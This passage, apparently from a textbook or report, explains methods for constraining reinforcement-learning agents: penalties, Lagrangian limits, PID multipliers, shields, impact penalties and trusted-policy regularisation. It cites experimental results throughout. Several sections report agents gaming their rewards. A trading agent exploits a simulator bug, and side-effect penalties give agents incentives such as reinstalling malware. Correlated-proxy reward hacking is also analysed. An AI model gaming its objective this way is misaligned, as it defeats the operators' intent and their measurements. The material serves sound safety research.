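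Training maximises expected payments over 35 years minus a weight times the average shortfall in the worst 5% of cases. The shortfall is the gap between the savings left at the end and a target that depends on who is still alive. Dang and Perumal trained policies at 22 weights from 0.15 to 100 and reported three in detail. Amounts are in thousands of Australian dollars, adjusted for inflation.

| Weight | Expected payments | Average shortfall in the worst 5% | Chance of running out of money |
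|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,860.4 | 1,218.0 | 26.7% |
| 1 | 1,704.8 | 840.5 | 12.6% |
| 15 | 1,584.8 | 793.3 | 12.0% |

Moving from the first policy to the second costs 41 cents in payments for each dollar of shortfall removed. Moving from the second to the third costs $2.54, about six times as much. Dang and Perumal place the knee near a weight of 1. Beyond that point, the chance of running out of money, which isn't part of the training objective, also hardly falls. Each price lies between the weights of the two policies it compares, so the results pass the check on training described earlier.

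Passing doesn't prove the policies are the best possible. The researchers evaluated them on 100 batches of 2,560 fresh simulated histories, so chance events in the test add little error. But they used only one training seed, and to make training more stable, they started each network after the first from the solution for the previous weight. A poor solution at one weight could therefore carry over to the next. The researchers might detect this kind of error by repeating the whole sweep with other seeds, but not by testing on more histories.

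Fresh episodes also share the simulator's assumptions. Dang and Perumal built both the training and the test histories by resampling market data from 1935 to 2022, so the test can't show how the policy would perform in a market unlike any in that period. Likewise, fresh episodes can't show how an agent would handle a kind of attack that the simulator leaves out.

### Averages that hide disasters

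The equal portfolio broke a rule on only 7.2% of days, but those included all 97 crisis days. The agents with a safety weight of 0.15 had an average violation rate of 4.8%, but 25.2% in crises. Their crisis rate was higher than at a weight of 0.10, although it varied too much between seeds to show that the larger weight did harm. If protection matters most under particular conditions, the operator should plot a separate frontier for those conditions.

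An average can also hide the size of a loss. A 2.2% chance of losing 300 and a 0.022% chance of losing 30,000 both cost about 6.7 per period on average, but only the second might bankrupt the company. Averaging over the worst 5% of periods doesn't distinguish them either, because both losses are rarer than that, so both averages are about 133. Over the worst 0.1% of periods, the averages are 300 and about 6,700. A tail measure therefore distinguishes these two losses only if it averages over less than 2.2% of periods, the share in which the smaller loss occurs.

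### Estimating rare breaches

Breach rates are hardest to measure for the safest policies because they rarely fail. Suppose an agent runs for 300 independent episodes without a breach. If the true breach rate were 1% per episode, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a breach.

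This makes the secure end of the frontier hard to measure precisely. In the operator example, penalties of 600 and 1,200 produce policies with breach probabilities of 0.56% and 0.14% per period. In a test of 300 periods, the riskier policy has a 19% chance of showing no breach and the safer one a 66% chance. Both could appear on the plot as perfectly secure, and the operator would then discard the safer one because it earns less.

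The calculation assumes that episodes are independent. If an agent keeps the same weak password for 300 consecutive periods and nobody happens to try it, those periods provide much less evidence than 300 independent episodes. The result applies only to the policy tested, not to one trained with a different seed.

Choosing the best of several results adds a further error. If ten policies each have a true breach rate of 1% and each runs for 300 episodes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows no breaches. An operator who picks that policy has probably picked a lucky one, and should test it again on new episodes before trusting the result.

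In a simulator, an operator can estimate the breach rate with less computation than waiting for breaches would take. If the simulator calculates a breach probability in each period before drawing the outcome, the operator can average those probabilities directly. The operator can also simulate only the periods with attacks. If attacks occur in one period out of 50, and the agent survives 300 independent simulated attacks, its breach rate is below about 1% per attack and therefore about 0.02% per period. Establishing the same limit with ordinary periods would take about 15,000 of them. This second method requires a reliable estimate of how often attacks occur, and an agent that behaves the same way when attacks are frequent as when they are rare.

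## Adding a price or a limit for a known cost

An operator that knows what the reward leaves out and can estimate the loss in money can subtract that amount from the reward. If it can't estimate the loss but knows how much risk it will accept, it can set a limit and have the training algorithm find the penalty needed to meet it. If an action must never happen, the operator can block it, provided it can predict what the action would do.

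### Charging for a known loss

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the loss occurs. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use such a reward without modification. The difficulty is choosing the penalty weight. In the operator example, the marginal rule gives these results:

| Charge per breach | Security share x | True value | Shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
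| 50 | 0 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 150 | 1/3 | 60 | 6.7 |
| 300 | 2/3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| 600 | 5/6 | 65 | 1.7 |

As shown earlier, a penalty of 100 or less does not improve security. An operator who set it at 50 and saw no improvement might conclude that penalties don't work, when this one was just too small.

Charging half the right amount loses four times as much value as charging double. True value stays above 60 here however high the charge, because a fully secure operator still makes sales. So an operator who is unsure of the damage should probably choose a higher charge. That advice fails when the only safe policy is to do nothing, because a large enough penalty then stops the agent from working.

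The damage from a breach also varies, and the right charge is the average damage rather than the typical damage. Suppose nine breaches in ten do 100 of damage and the tenth does 2,100. The average is 300, and charging that amount for each breach leads the agent to choose x = 2/3. A charge of 100, the usual damage, would lead it to choose no security.

If the simulator calculates the breach probability in each period, the operator can charge 300 times that probability every period instead of 300 per breach. The average charge is the same, but at x = 2/3 the agent pays 6.7 every period instead of 300 in about one period out of 45. The agent should therefore need much less experience to learn what security is worth.

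### A payment-fraud reward from 2021

Card payments are a convenient case for direct charging because each fraud has a known price. Vimal and Wadhwa (2021), in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud*, trained an agent to approve or decline each payment on behalf of the bank that issued the card. Security here means keeping out fraudulent payments. The bank earns a fee of about 2% on a genuine payment but loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, so the first part of the reward was:

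| | Genuine payment | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +0.02 × log(amount) | −log(amount) |
| Decline | −0.02 × log(amount) | +log(amount) |

One approved fraud cancels the reward from 50 genuine payments of the same size. If a payment has probability q of being a fraud, approving it scores better than declining it when 0.02(1 − q) > q, or when q is below about 2%. A bank that compared its expected fee with its expected loss would use the same cut-off.

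The logarithm is harder to justify. It makes a $10,000 fraud count only twice as much as a $100 fraud, although the bank loses 100 times as much. For payments under a dollar, the logarithm is negative, so the formula as written rewards approving a fraud.

The second part depended on two recent error rates, the share of genuine payments declined and the share of frauds approved. The researchers scaled it so that its maximum contribution per episode was about the same as the first part's. A setting called β controlled the weight given to the frauds. On one dataset, raising β from 0.5 to 3 reduced approved frauds from 229 to 213 per 10,000 payments and lowered the approval rate from 97.5% to 96.0%.

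Vimal and Wadhwa tested the agent on two public datasets against two agents with other rewards and five ordinary classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. They reported the dollar value of the payments each method approved, so one can use the 2% fee to calculate what the bank would have earned. On the European card data, their agent would have netted about $86,800, the most of the eight methods but only about $550 more than the next best. On the other dataset, where 3.5% of payments were frauds, it would have collected about $310,000 in fees and lost $482,000 to fraud, whereas declining every payment would have lost nothing. Only one of the other seven methods would have done worse than their agent on this dataset.

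The agent therefore performed badly under the bank's own revenue model, even though its reward was built from that model. The logarithm and the lenient β of 0.5 are likely reasons, though poor learning could also be responsible. The classifier XGBoost scored higher than the agent on both datasets on F1, a standard measure of detection accuracy. An operator who adds a charge should check how much money the resulting policy makes or loses, even if the reward was meant to represent money. The tests also supplied the true label of each payment immediately, whereas banks often learn of a fraud much later.

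### Setting a limit on risk

Sometimes nobody can agree on the damage from a breach, but a regulator or board has decided how many breaches it will tolerate. Constrained training uses such a limit directly. Write R(π) for the average revenue of policy π, C(π) for its breach probability and d for the limit. The problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Most algorithms turn this into a reward with an adjustable penalty, using a function called the Lagrangian:

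L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ can't be negative and acts as the charge per breach. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ according to the measured breach probability:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size that the designer chooses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price that rises while the agent exceeds its limit and can fall once the agent is safe.

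Suppose the operator limits the breach probability to 2.2% (exactly 1/45), with λ starting at 200 and η at 2,000. At a charge of 200, the agent chooses x = 1/2 and has a breach probability of 5%, 2.8 percentage points above the limit. The update adds 2,000 × 0.028, or about 56, so λ rises to 256. The agent then chooses more security, the breach probability falls to 3.1%, and the next update adds only 17. The charge keeps rising by smaller amounts and settles at 300, because at that charge the agent chooses x = 2/3 and just meets the limit.

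The operator has reached the policy that a charge of 300 would have produced, without estimating the damage. But this happened only because the limit was chosen to match that charge. A limit of 10% would lead to a multiplier of about 141, and a limit of 0.1% to about 1,414. Managers can therefore check the limit by comparing the final multiplier with what they think a breach costs. If they think it costs about 300 and the multiplier has settled at 1,414, either the limit is stricter than they would want or they have a reason for it other than money.

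The agent also responds differently to a price than to a limit when circumstances change. Suppose security becomes twice as expensive, so that each unit of x costs 80 in revenue. With a fixed charge of 300, the agent cuts security to x = 1/3 and the breach probability rises to 8.9%. With the 2.2% limit, the agent keeps security at x = 2/3 and the multiplier doubles to 600. If a breach really costs 300, the fixed charge gives the better result, with a true value of 46.7 compared with 40. But if the 2.2% limit is set by law, the agent with the fixed charge now breaks the law.

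### Multipliers that swing back and forth

The multiplier may not settle. Here are the first few updates in the operator example with two step sizes, assuming that the agent fully adapts to each new charge:

| Update | λ with η = 2,000 | Breach probability | λ with η = 20,000 | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 5.0% | 200 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 256 | 3.1% | 756 | 0.35% |
| 2 | 272 | 2.7% | 381 | 1.4% |
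| 3 | 282 | 2.5% | 212 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 288 | 2.4% | 657 | 0.46% |

With the larger step, the agent alternates between too much security and too little. The policy the operator gets depends on when training stops, and the average breach probability over the whole run is a poor guide to how secure that policy is.

A small step doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent then breaks the limit for longer before the charge is high enough to stop it. In real training, the policy also needs time to adapt to each new charge. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes the swings to this kind of lag. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it stays high for a while after the agent becomes safe.

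Choosing the exact best multiplier λ at every step would be worse. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range. The multiplier would be zero whenever the agent was even slightly under the limit and at its maximum whenever the agent was even slightly over. Yu, Song and colleagues call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and propose a modified objective that avoids it.

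A more common remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to set the multiplier, λ, with a PID controller, the kind of device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), the controller calculates λ from the size of the current violation, the accumulated violation and the trend in the cost. Using the current violation lets λ drop as soon as the violation ends. Using the trend lets λ rise while violations are becoming more frequent, before a large total builds up. The method usually also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't make the updates to the policy too large. *CSPO* (2026) points out that PID control gives the designer more settings to tune.

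Some of the frontiers described earlier have no penalty that selects a compromise, and no controller can find one there by adjusting the penalty. If the agent jumps from no security to full security at a charge of 200, a controller enforcing a 10% limit will move the multiplier back and forth across 200. To get a compromise, the operator would have to mix the two policies by hand.

### What prices and limits cost in reward

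*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compared these methods in six tasks built on the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. Security here means avoiding a particular kind of harm. In Remedy Rush, for example, the agent collects health items and should avoid poison. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies and should spare the neutral characters nearby. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down into a cave and should avoid falls that injure it. In Armament Burden, it gathers weapons and should not exceed its carrying capacity.

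All the agents used PPO, a standard algorithm that restricts how much the policy can change in one update. They trained for 500 million steps with five seeds each. The table gives average reward and cost at the easiest level. The cost limits seem to be about 5 in Remedy Rush and Collateral Damage and about 50 in the other two tasks, because the agents with a limit mostly ended up near those costs.

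| Task (reward / cost) | Costs ignored | Fixed penalty of 1 | Lagrangian | PID-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 / 109 | 5.5 / 3.7 | 7.5 / 52 | 9.0 / 50 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 / 52 | 28.2 / 6.8 | 36.4 / 5.3 | 38.2 / 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 / 41 | 68.7 / 24 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243 / 476 | 238 / 0.7 | 147 / 45 | 232 / 44 |

Across all six tasks at this level, the PID-controlled agents earned between 5% and 45% less than agents that ignored costs, and the plain Lagrangian agents earned between 18% and 63% less. The PID version earned more than the plain one on every task, at a similar or lower cost. Tomilin and colleagues say the plain version failed to stay within its limits because the multiplier kept changing.

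These percentages overstate how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. In Precipice Plunge, the agent with a fixed penalty earned more than either agent with a limit and took almost no damage, so the other two earned well below what was possible at their level of damage. A person who played ten episodes of Armament Burden earned a reward of 18.6 at a cost of 43. That reward was about twice the PID agent's and more than that of the agent that ignored costs. The person could use more of the game's controls, but the comparison still suggests much of the lost reward comes from poor learning.

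The same penalty of 1 was too strict in Armament Burden and far too lenient in Collateral Damage. A separate set of runs varied it:

| Penalty weight | Remedy Rush (reward / cost) | Collateral Damage | Precipice Plunge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 / 50.5 | 109.6 / 41.3 | 610 / 408 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 86.7 / 33.2 | 442 / 399 |
| 1 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 64.8 / 24.6 | 197 / 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 / 0.03 | 30.4 / 8.6 | 203 / 1.2 |

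The rewards in these runs aren't comparable with those in the main table, but the runs do show that a weight that works in one task is a poor guide to what will work in another, even in the same simulator. At a weight of 2, one agent had stopped collecting anything while another was still above its limit.

Precipice Plunge shows how a penalty weight can be too small to matter. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly reduced the damage, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 almost eliminated the damage. The game's formulas suggest why. The agent earns 0.05 for each unit of depth, and a fall of more than 96 units does 0.1 of damage for each further unit. Beyond that depth, each unit changes the score by 0.05 − 0.1w, where w is the penalty weight, so falling further raises the score if w is below 0.5 and lowers it if w is above 0.5. An operator can often work out such a threshold on paper and avoid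 several training runs.

When Tomilin and colleagues made the rules absolute, so that a single violation ended the episode or erased the agent's progress, the Lagrangian agents earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks. Exploring was penalized so heavily that they learned to avoid it. Starting with easier conditions may help. Under the ordinary limits, a PID agent that trained for 100 million steps on each level of Remedy Rush earned 18.8 on the hardest level, while one that spent all 300 million steps on that level earned 6.7, and both stayed within the limit.

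### Industrial problems with many limits

A factory or power company has many limits, whereas each Doom task has one. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight constrained algorithms on operations problems such as managing stock, scheduling generators and blending chemicals. Security here means staying within operating limits, such as those on storage or how quickly a generator can change its output. The problems are written as explicit formulas, so an ordinary optimiser could calculate the best possible reward for comparison.

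The researchers counted a problem as solved if an algorithm came within 35% of the best reward and kept its total violations below 25. By this fairly generous standard, five of the eight problems they discuss in detail were solved by at least one algorithm. No algorithm solved the blending problem or the two factory-scheduling problems.

The most reliable algorithm, a Lagrangian method that restricts the size of each policy update, stayed within the violation budget in five cases, while a PID-controlled method did so in only one. The PID method used a different learning algorithm, one that reuses old experience, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those from Doom. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that old experience misrepresents how often the current policy breaks its limits. The controller can respond only to the violations that are measured, so accurate measurement probably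 matters more than the formula for the multiplier.

The researchers also attribute the failures to the multiplier reacting to noisy and outdated information. In these problems, a slightly larger batch can make an entire production schedule impossible, and the violation may appear several periods after the decision that caused it. Some algorithms also had very different violation costs in training and testing, which is another reason to test the final policy on fresh episodes.

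An operator may not need an agent for problems like these, because the optimiser found the best schedule while obeying every limit. Learning is more useful when conditions are uncertain or the problem is too large to solve exactly.

### Limits on an average

Most constrained training limits an average, so it has the weakness of averages described earlier. An agent that has no breaches in 95% of periods and a 44% chance of one in each of the remaining 5% meets a 2.2% limit on the average breach rate, even if customers' payment data is exposed in that 5%.

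The operator can set a separate limit for those periods, or limit the average damage in the worst few per cent of episodes. A more detailed approach uses a second neural network to calculate a multiplier for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network makes the swings worse. The network can also set the multiplier too high in safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. The paper adds a penalty on the square of each violation to stabilise training.

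None of these methods prevents violations while the agent is learning. The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a running business.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that are too dangerous. Unlike a penalty, it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it works from the first step of training.

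The simplest shields concern only the agent's own actions. The operator could forbid the agent from deleting backups or, as in an earlier example, from setting x below 2/3. The second rule leads even an agent rewarded only for revenue to the best policy, but the operator has to know that 2/3 is the right minimum.

Shields for outcomes are more difficult, because an action may be harmless now and lead to trouble later. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to guarantee that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit p. Security here means staying out of those states. The method works as follows:

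1. For every state, calculate the lowest achievable probability of ending up in an unsafe state, assuming the most careful behaviour from then on. This is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state, it is the average over the possible next states, under whichever action makes that average smallest. A computer repeats the calculation until the numbers settle, and the guarantee requires an estimate that is never too low.
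2. Give the agent a risk budget, which starts at p.
3. With each action, let the agent divide its budget among the states that might follow. The average of the new budgets can't exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than its minimum from step 1.
4. Train with any ordinary algorithm, allowing only choices that satisfy these rules.

Suppose the operator's agent has a budget of 5% and considers an action with a 2% chance of a breach. That chance uses 2 percentage points of the budget. The remaining 3 points are spread over the 98% of outcomes without a breach, so if no breach occurs, the new budget is 3/0.98, or about 3.06%. The shield would then allow another action with a 2% risk but block one with a 4% risk.

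Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys the rules stays within p, both during and after training. They also prove that, if the probabilities in step 1 are exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit.

The guarantee depends on a correct model of how each action affects safety, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a version of Pac-Man, the model included the player and the ghost but not the coins, and still had more than 100,000 states. An operator who faces human intruders has no such model. If the true chance of a breach is 10% but the model's estimate is 2%, the agent can use up its real budget in one step without the shield detecting it.

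In six small test environments, the shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout. In four of them, where reaching a goal gave a reward of 1, the agents came close to the maximum reward. They usually learned slightly more slowly than agents with no restrictions. The delay was much longer in a task where the direct route ran through lava and the safe one went over a bridge. A Lagrangian agent and one trained with another constrained method, CPO, seemed to learn the limits but earned clearly less reward.

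This comparison favours the shield, because it had the safety model and the other two methods had to learn from experience. Training was also short, at most 500,000 steps compared with 500 million in Doom. The results show how valuable a good safety model is, but not which method an operator without one should choose.

### A penalty that made a loophole more attractive

Penalties and limits both depend on a sound simulator and sound measurement. If either is faulty, a stronger penalty can push the agent further towards exploiting the fault. The penalty per security alert described earlier is a mild case. Raising it from 300 to 3,000 would leave the agent at x = 0, where nobody is there to raise an alert.

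Gautam (2026), in *Empirical Limits of Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning versus Gas-Aware Routing*, found a more serious case in a cryptocurrency trading simulator. The agent had to sell a stock of tokens within 20 rounds on an exchange where a formula sets the price. Anyone can see an order before it goes through, so an attacker can sell the same token just before the agent does, which lowers the price the agent receives, and then buy it back at a lower price. The attack is worthwhile only if the profit exceeds the network's transaction fee, and larger orders are more profitable to attack. Security here means avoiding these attacks and the poor returns that follow.

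The training objective was the agent's average proceeds minus λ times its average loss in the worst episodes, where λ is a risk penalty weight that stays fixed during training.

An early version of the simulator had a fault. It sold any tokens left over at the end in one large order, and the code for that order skipped the attacker. An agent could therefore wait until the end and sell everything in complete safety. Gautam trained agents with five seeds at each of five weights, then tested the same agents after fixing the fault:

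| Risk weight λ | Proceeds with the fault | Proceeds after the fix | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167,757 | 46,845 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 159,229 | 51,095 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 167,900 | 52,795 | 69% |
| 1 | 168,359 | 37,387 | 78% |
| 3 | 168,406 | 19,792 | 88% |

Gautam explains that waiting gave the agent nearly the same proceeds every time, so a penalty on bad outcomes made waiting even more attractive. Proceeds varied very little between seeds for the agents with the two highest weights, which fits this explanation.

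However, the penalty didn't cause the gaming, since the agents with no penalty also lost 72% after the fix, slightly more than those with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Only the two highest weights clearly made things worse. The table gives no spread between seeds for the results after the fix, so the differences among the three lowest weights may be due to chance.

Fixing the fault took one line of code. Gautam then trained new agents in the corrected simulator, this time selling half as many tokens. Agents trained without a penalty earned 45,863 on average, and those trained with one earned 24% to 40% less. He found no compensating benefit, but he plotted risk as the variation in results between seeds, not as the loss in the worst episodes, which the penalty was meant to reduce. The penalty may therefore have had a benefit that the plot doesn't show.

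A hand-written rule did better than every trained agent. In each round, it calculated the largest order that wouldn't be worth attacking and sold that amount, which brought in 58,786. The rule works much like a shield. It was possible because the simulator's attacker followed a known formula, but real attackers are less predictable.

The same kind of rule could have exposed the fault earlier. In the first experiment, the rule earned 58,751 under the corrected code, while the agents in the faulty simulator earned nearly three times as much. The agents with the heaviest penalty also had the highest average proceeds and the smallest variation. Protection usually costs some revenue, so when a stronger penalty appears to improve both revenue and safety, an operator should check what the agent is doing before accepting the result.

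## Protecting costs that nobody listed

If the audit misses a cost, the operator can't set a penalty or a limit for it, but can still restrain the agent indirectly. The operator can penalize the agent for closing off options, keep it near a policy that people trust, have it treat the reward as incomplete evidence of what the operator wants, or ask people to compare its behaviour with an alternative.

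### Charging for lost options

Breaking a vase and deleting a file both make some things impossible afterwards. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward for that loss without mentioning vases or files. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) builds such a penalty from a baseline state, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it.

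Their measure, relative reachability, looks at how easily the agent could still get to every other state. Write R(a; s) for the reachability of state s from state a, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average over all states s of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In a world of ten states, the penalty is 0.1 for an action that puts one state out of reach and 0.6 for an action that puts six out of reach. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act. Under that measure, an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β times the penalty, so a large enough task reward can still justify an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

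The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is doing nothing from the start, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. A security agent rewarded for removing malware might similarly reinstall it after collecting the reward. To avoid both problems, the 2018 paper used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only.

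Attainable utility preservation replaces reachability with the ability to earn other rewards. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave the agent this reward for taking action a in state s:

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over n auxiliary rewards, which need not be related to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The reasoning is that an action that hardly changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably won't ruin its ability to pursue the true goal.

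Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The unlisted cost was damage to nearby green cells, which the reward did not account for. The method needed only one auxiliary reward, generated by a network that compressed the agent's view into one number. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm on the task reward alone.

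| Task | Side effects, relative to the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

Agents trained with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, did less damage in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world changes by itself, they usually earned no reward.

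These results are encouraging for a method that had no information about green cells, but the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels but stayed below the ordinary agent's. The method also depends on λ. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents and adjusted its weight after each outcome to hold violations near a target rate. This requires someone to detect the violations.

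### Security lost by doing nothing

Neither penalty handles unpatched software well. Suppose the operator's agent has to install every security update itself. If it does nothing, the software stays unpatched, but the penalty is zero because doing nothing is the baseline.

Attainable utility preservation can even discourage the update, because it penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve, including an improvement. Suppose an auxiliary reward function rewards keeping a server running, and the agent could expect to score 0.8 on it without the update and 1 with the update. Installing the update then incurs a penalty of 0.2λ, and leaving the software alone incurs none. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it wouldn't penalize an update that the agent could undo. But it wouldn't penalize neglect either, and neglect would still bring in more revenue.

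This follows from the purpose of the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) wanted to keep the agent from interfering with other people's business. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they write that bad outcomes of the default course of action "don't count as side effects", since the agent didn't cause them. Under such a rule, an intruder breaking in through unpatched software doesn't count as a side effect, just as the customer eating the sushi doesn't.

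The penalty's effect depends on what counts as "doing nothing." If updates install automatically unless the agent postpones them, postponing is an action and can be penalized. If staff would resume the job and install updates every week once the agent was switched off, a baseline defined that way would include patched software. The 2020 paper leaves the choice of baseline open.

An agent can also neglect to prevent damage from its own earlier actions. In an example from the same paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. An operator's agent might likewise open a port in the firewall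 for a supplier and never close it. The 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. But that baseline also led an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

### Staying near a trusted policy

If the operator wants its baseline to include patched software, it can use a real policy, such as the way its staff have been running the service. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan developed this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers usually imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and choose a score that correlates with good results within it. Average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. But people hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so normal driving doesn't show whether average speed is still a useful measure when cars do that. Training favours any behaviour that scores highly, including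 behaviour for which the correlation no longer holds.

The same happens in the operator example if staff have always kept x between 2/3 and 1, where revenue is a good proxy. Training on revenue lowers x to zero, and the staff's records contain no evidence about values that low.

Laidlaw and his co-authors call the result reward hacking if the trained policy has a lower true reward than the trusted one. To prevent this, they train the agent to maximise

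proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, both measured under the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is large when the agent often gets into situations that the trusted policy rarely does. λ is 0.44σ when r is 0.9 and 0.87σ when r is 0.5.

They prove that a policy earns more true reward than the trusted policy whenever its gain in proxy return, measured in units of σ, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). If r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, for example, a gain of more than 0.44 is enough. The proof covers only policies that do nothing beyond what the trusted policy sometimes does. The operator also needs some idea of r, which means knowing roughly how good ordinary behaviour is by the true objective.

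The divergence compares the situations the policies reach as well as the actions they take, because small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, suppose a new vulnerability appears on half of all days and the staff repair one on 55% of days, so the backlog stays small. An agent that repairs one on 45% of days behaves much like the staff on any given day, but its backlog grows by about 18 vulnerabilities a year.

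The usual penalty in language-model training, KL divergence, compares only actions. It also grows slowly for unusual behaviour, because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes that behaviour. If the behaviour goes from 10 to 100 times as likely, the logarithm doubles, while the corresponding term in χ² divergence grows about tenfold.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds in three simulators. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and both penalties use χ².

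| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented the collapse in every environment. In traffic and glucose, it also closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and the agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic it closed only 11%. These figures overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because they come from the weight that scored best on the true reward, which an operator couldn't see.

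A 2026 follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calls the method's worst-case guarantee weak. It instead trains the agent against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy. The resulting formula looks similar but divides the penalty weight by r. This makes little difference at a correlation of 0.9 but more than triples the weight at 0.3, so the agent is much more careful when the proxy is poor. Agents trained this way had better worst-case returns in all five test environments. In a second version, the designer supplies a list of features that the true reward might depend on. This improves the results and makes them easier to interpret, but a cost that nobody listed would be missing from those features too.

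All these methods fail if the trusted policy is careless. An agent that stays close to the behavior of staff who never installed updates won't install them either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method with weaker reference policies, including some that imitated a few demonstrations. They used the true reward to choose the form and weight of the penalty, to give the method its best chance, but it still did worse than their own method, which learns from feedback.

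### Stopping early

An easier way to keep an agent from giving up too much security is to stop training sooner. The operator's agent, for instance, passes the best policy as training moves it from x = 1 to x = 0, but the operator can't tell from revenue when to stop.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a rule for when to stop training, given a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward might differ. It treats rewards as directions and measures the difference as an angle. Training stops once further progress on the proxy could lower some true reward within that limit. The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every case tested, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The researchers had to approximate the rule because calculating it exactly becomes infeasible as the number of possible policies grows.

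The operator would have to supply the angle, which can't be worked out from the revenue figures. Stopping after a fixed number of steps doesn't require the angle, but it comes without a guarantee. Neither method helps an agent that starts at x = 0, because it has no security to lose.

### Treating the reward as evidence

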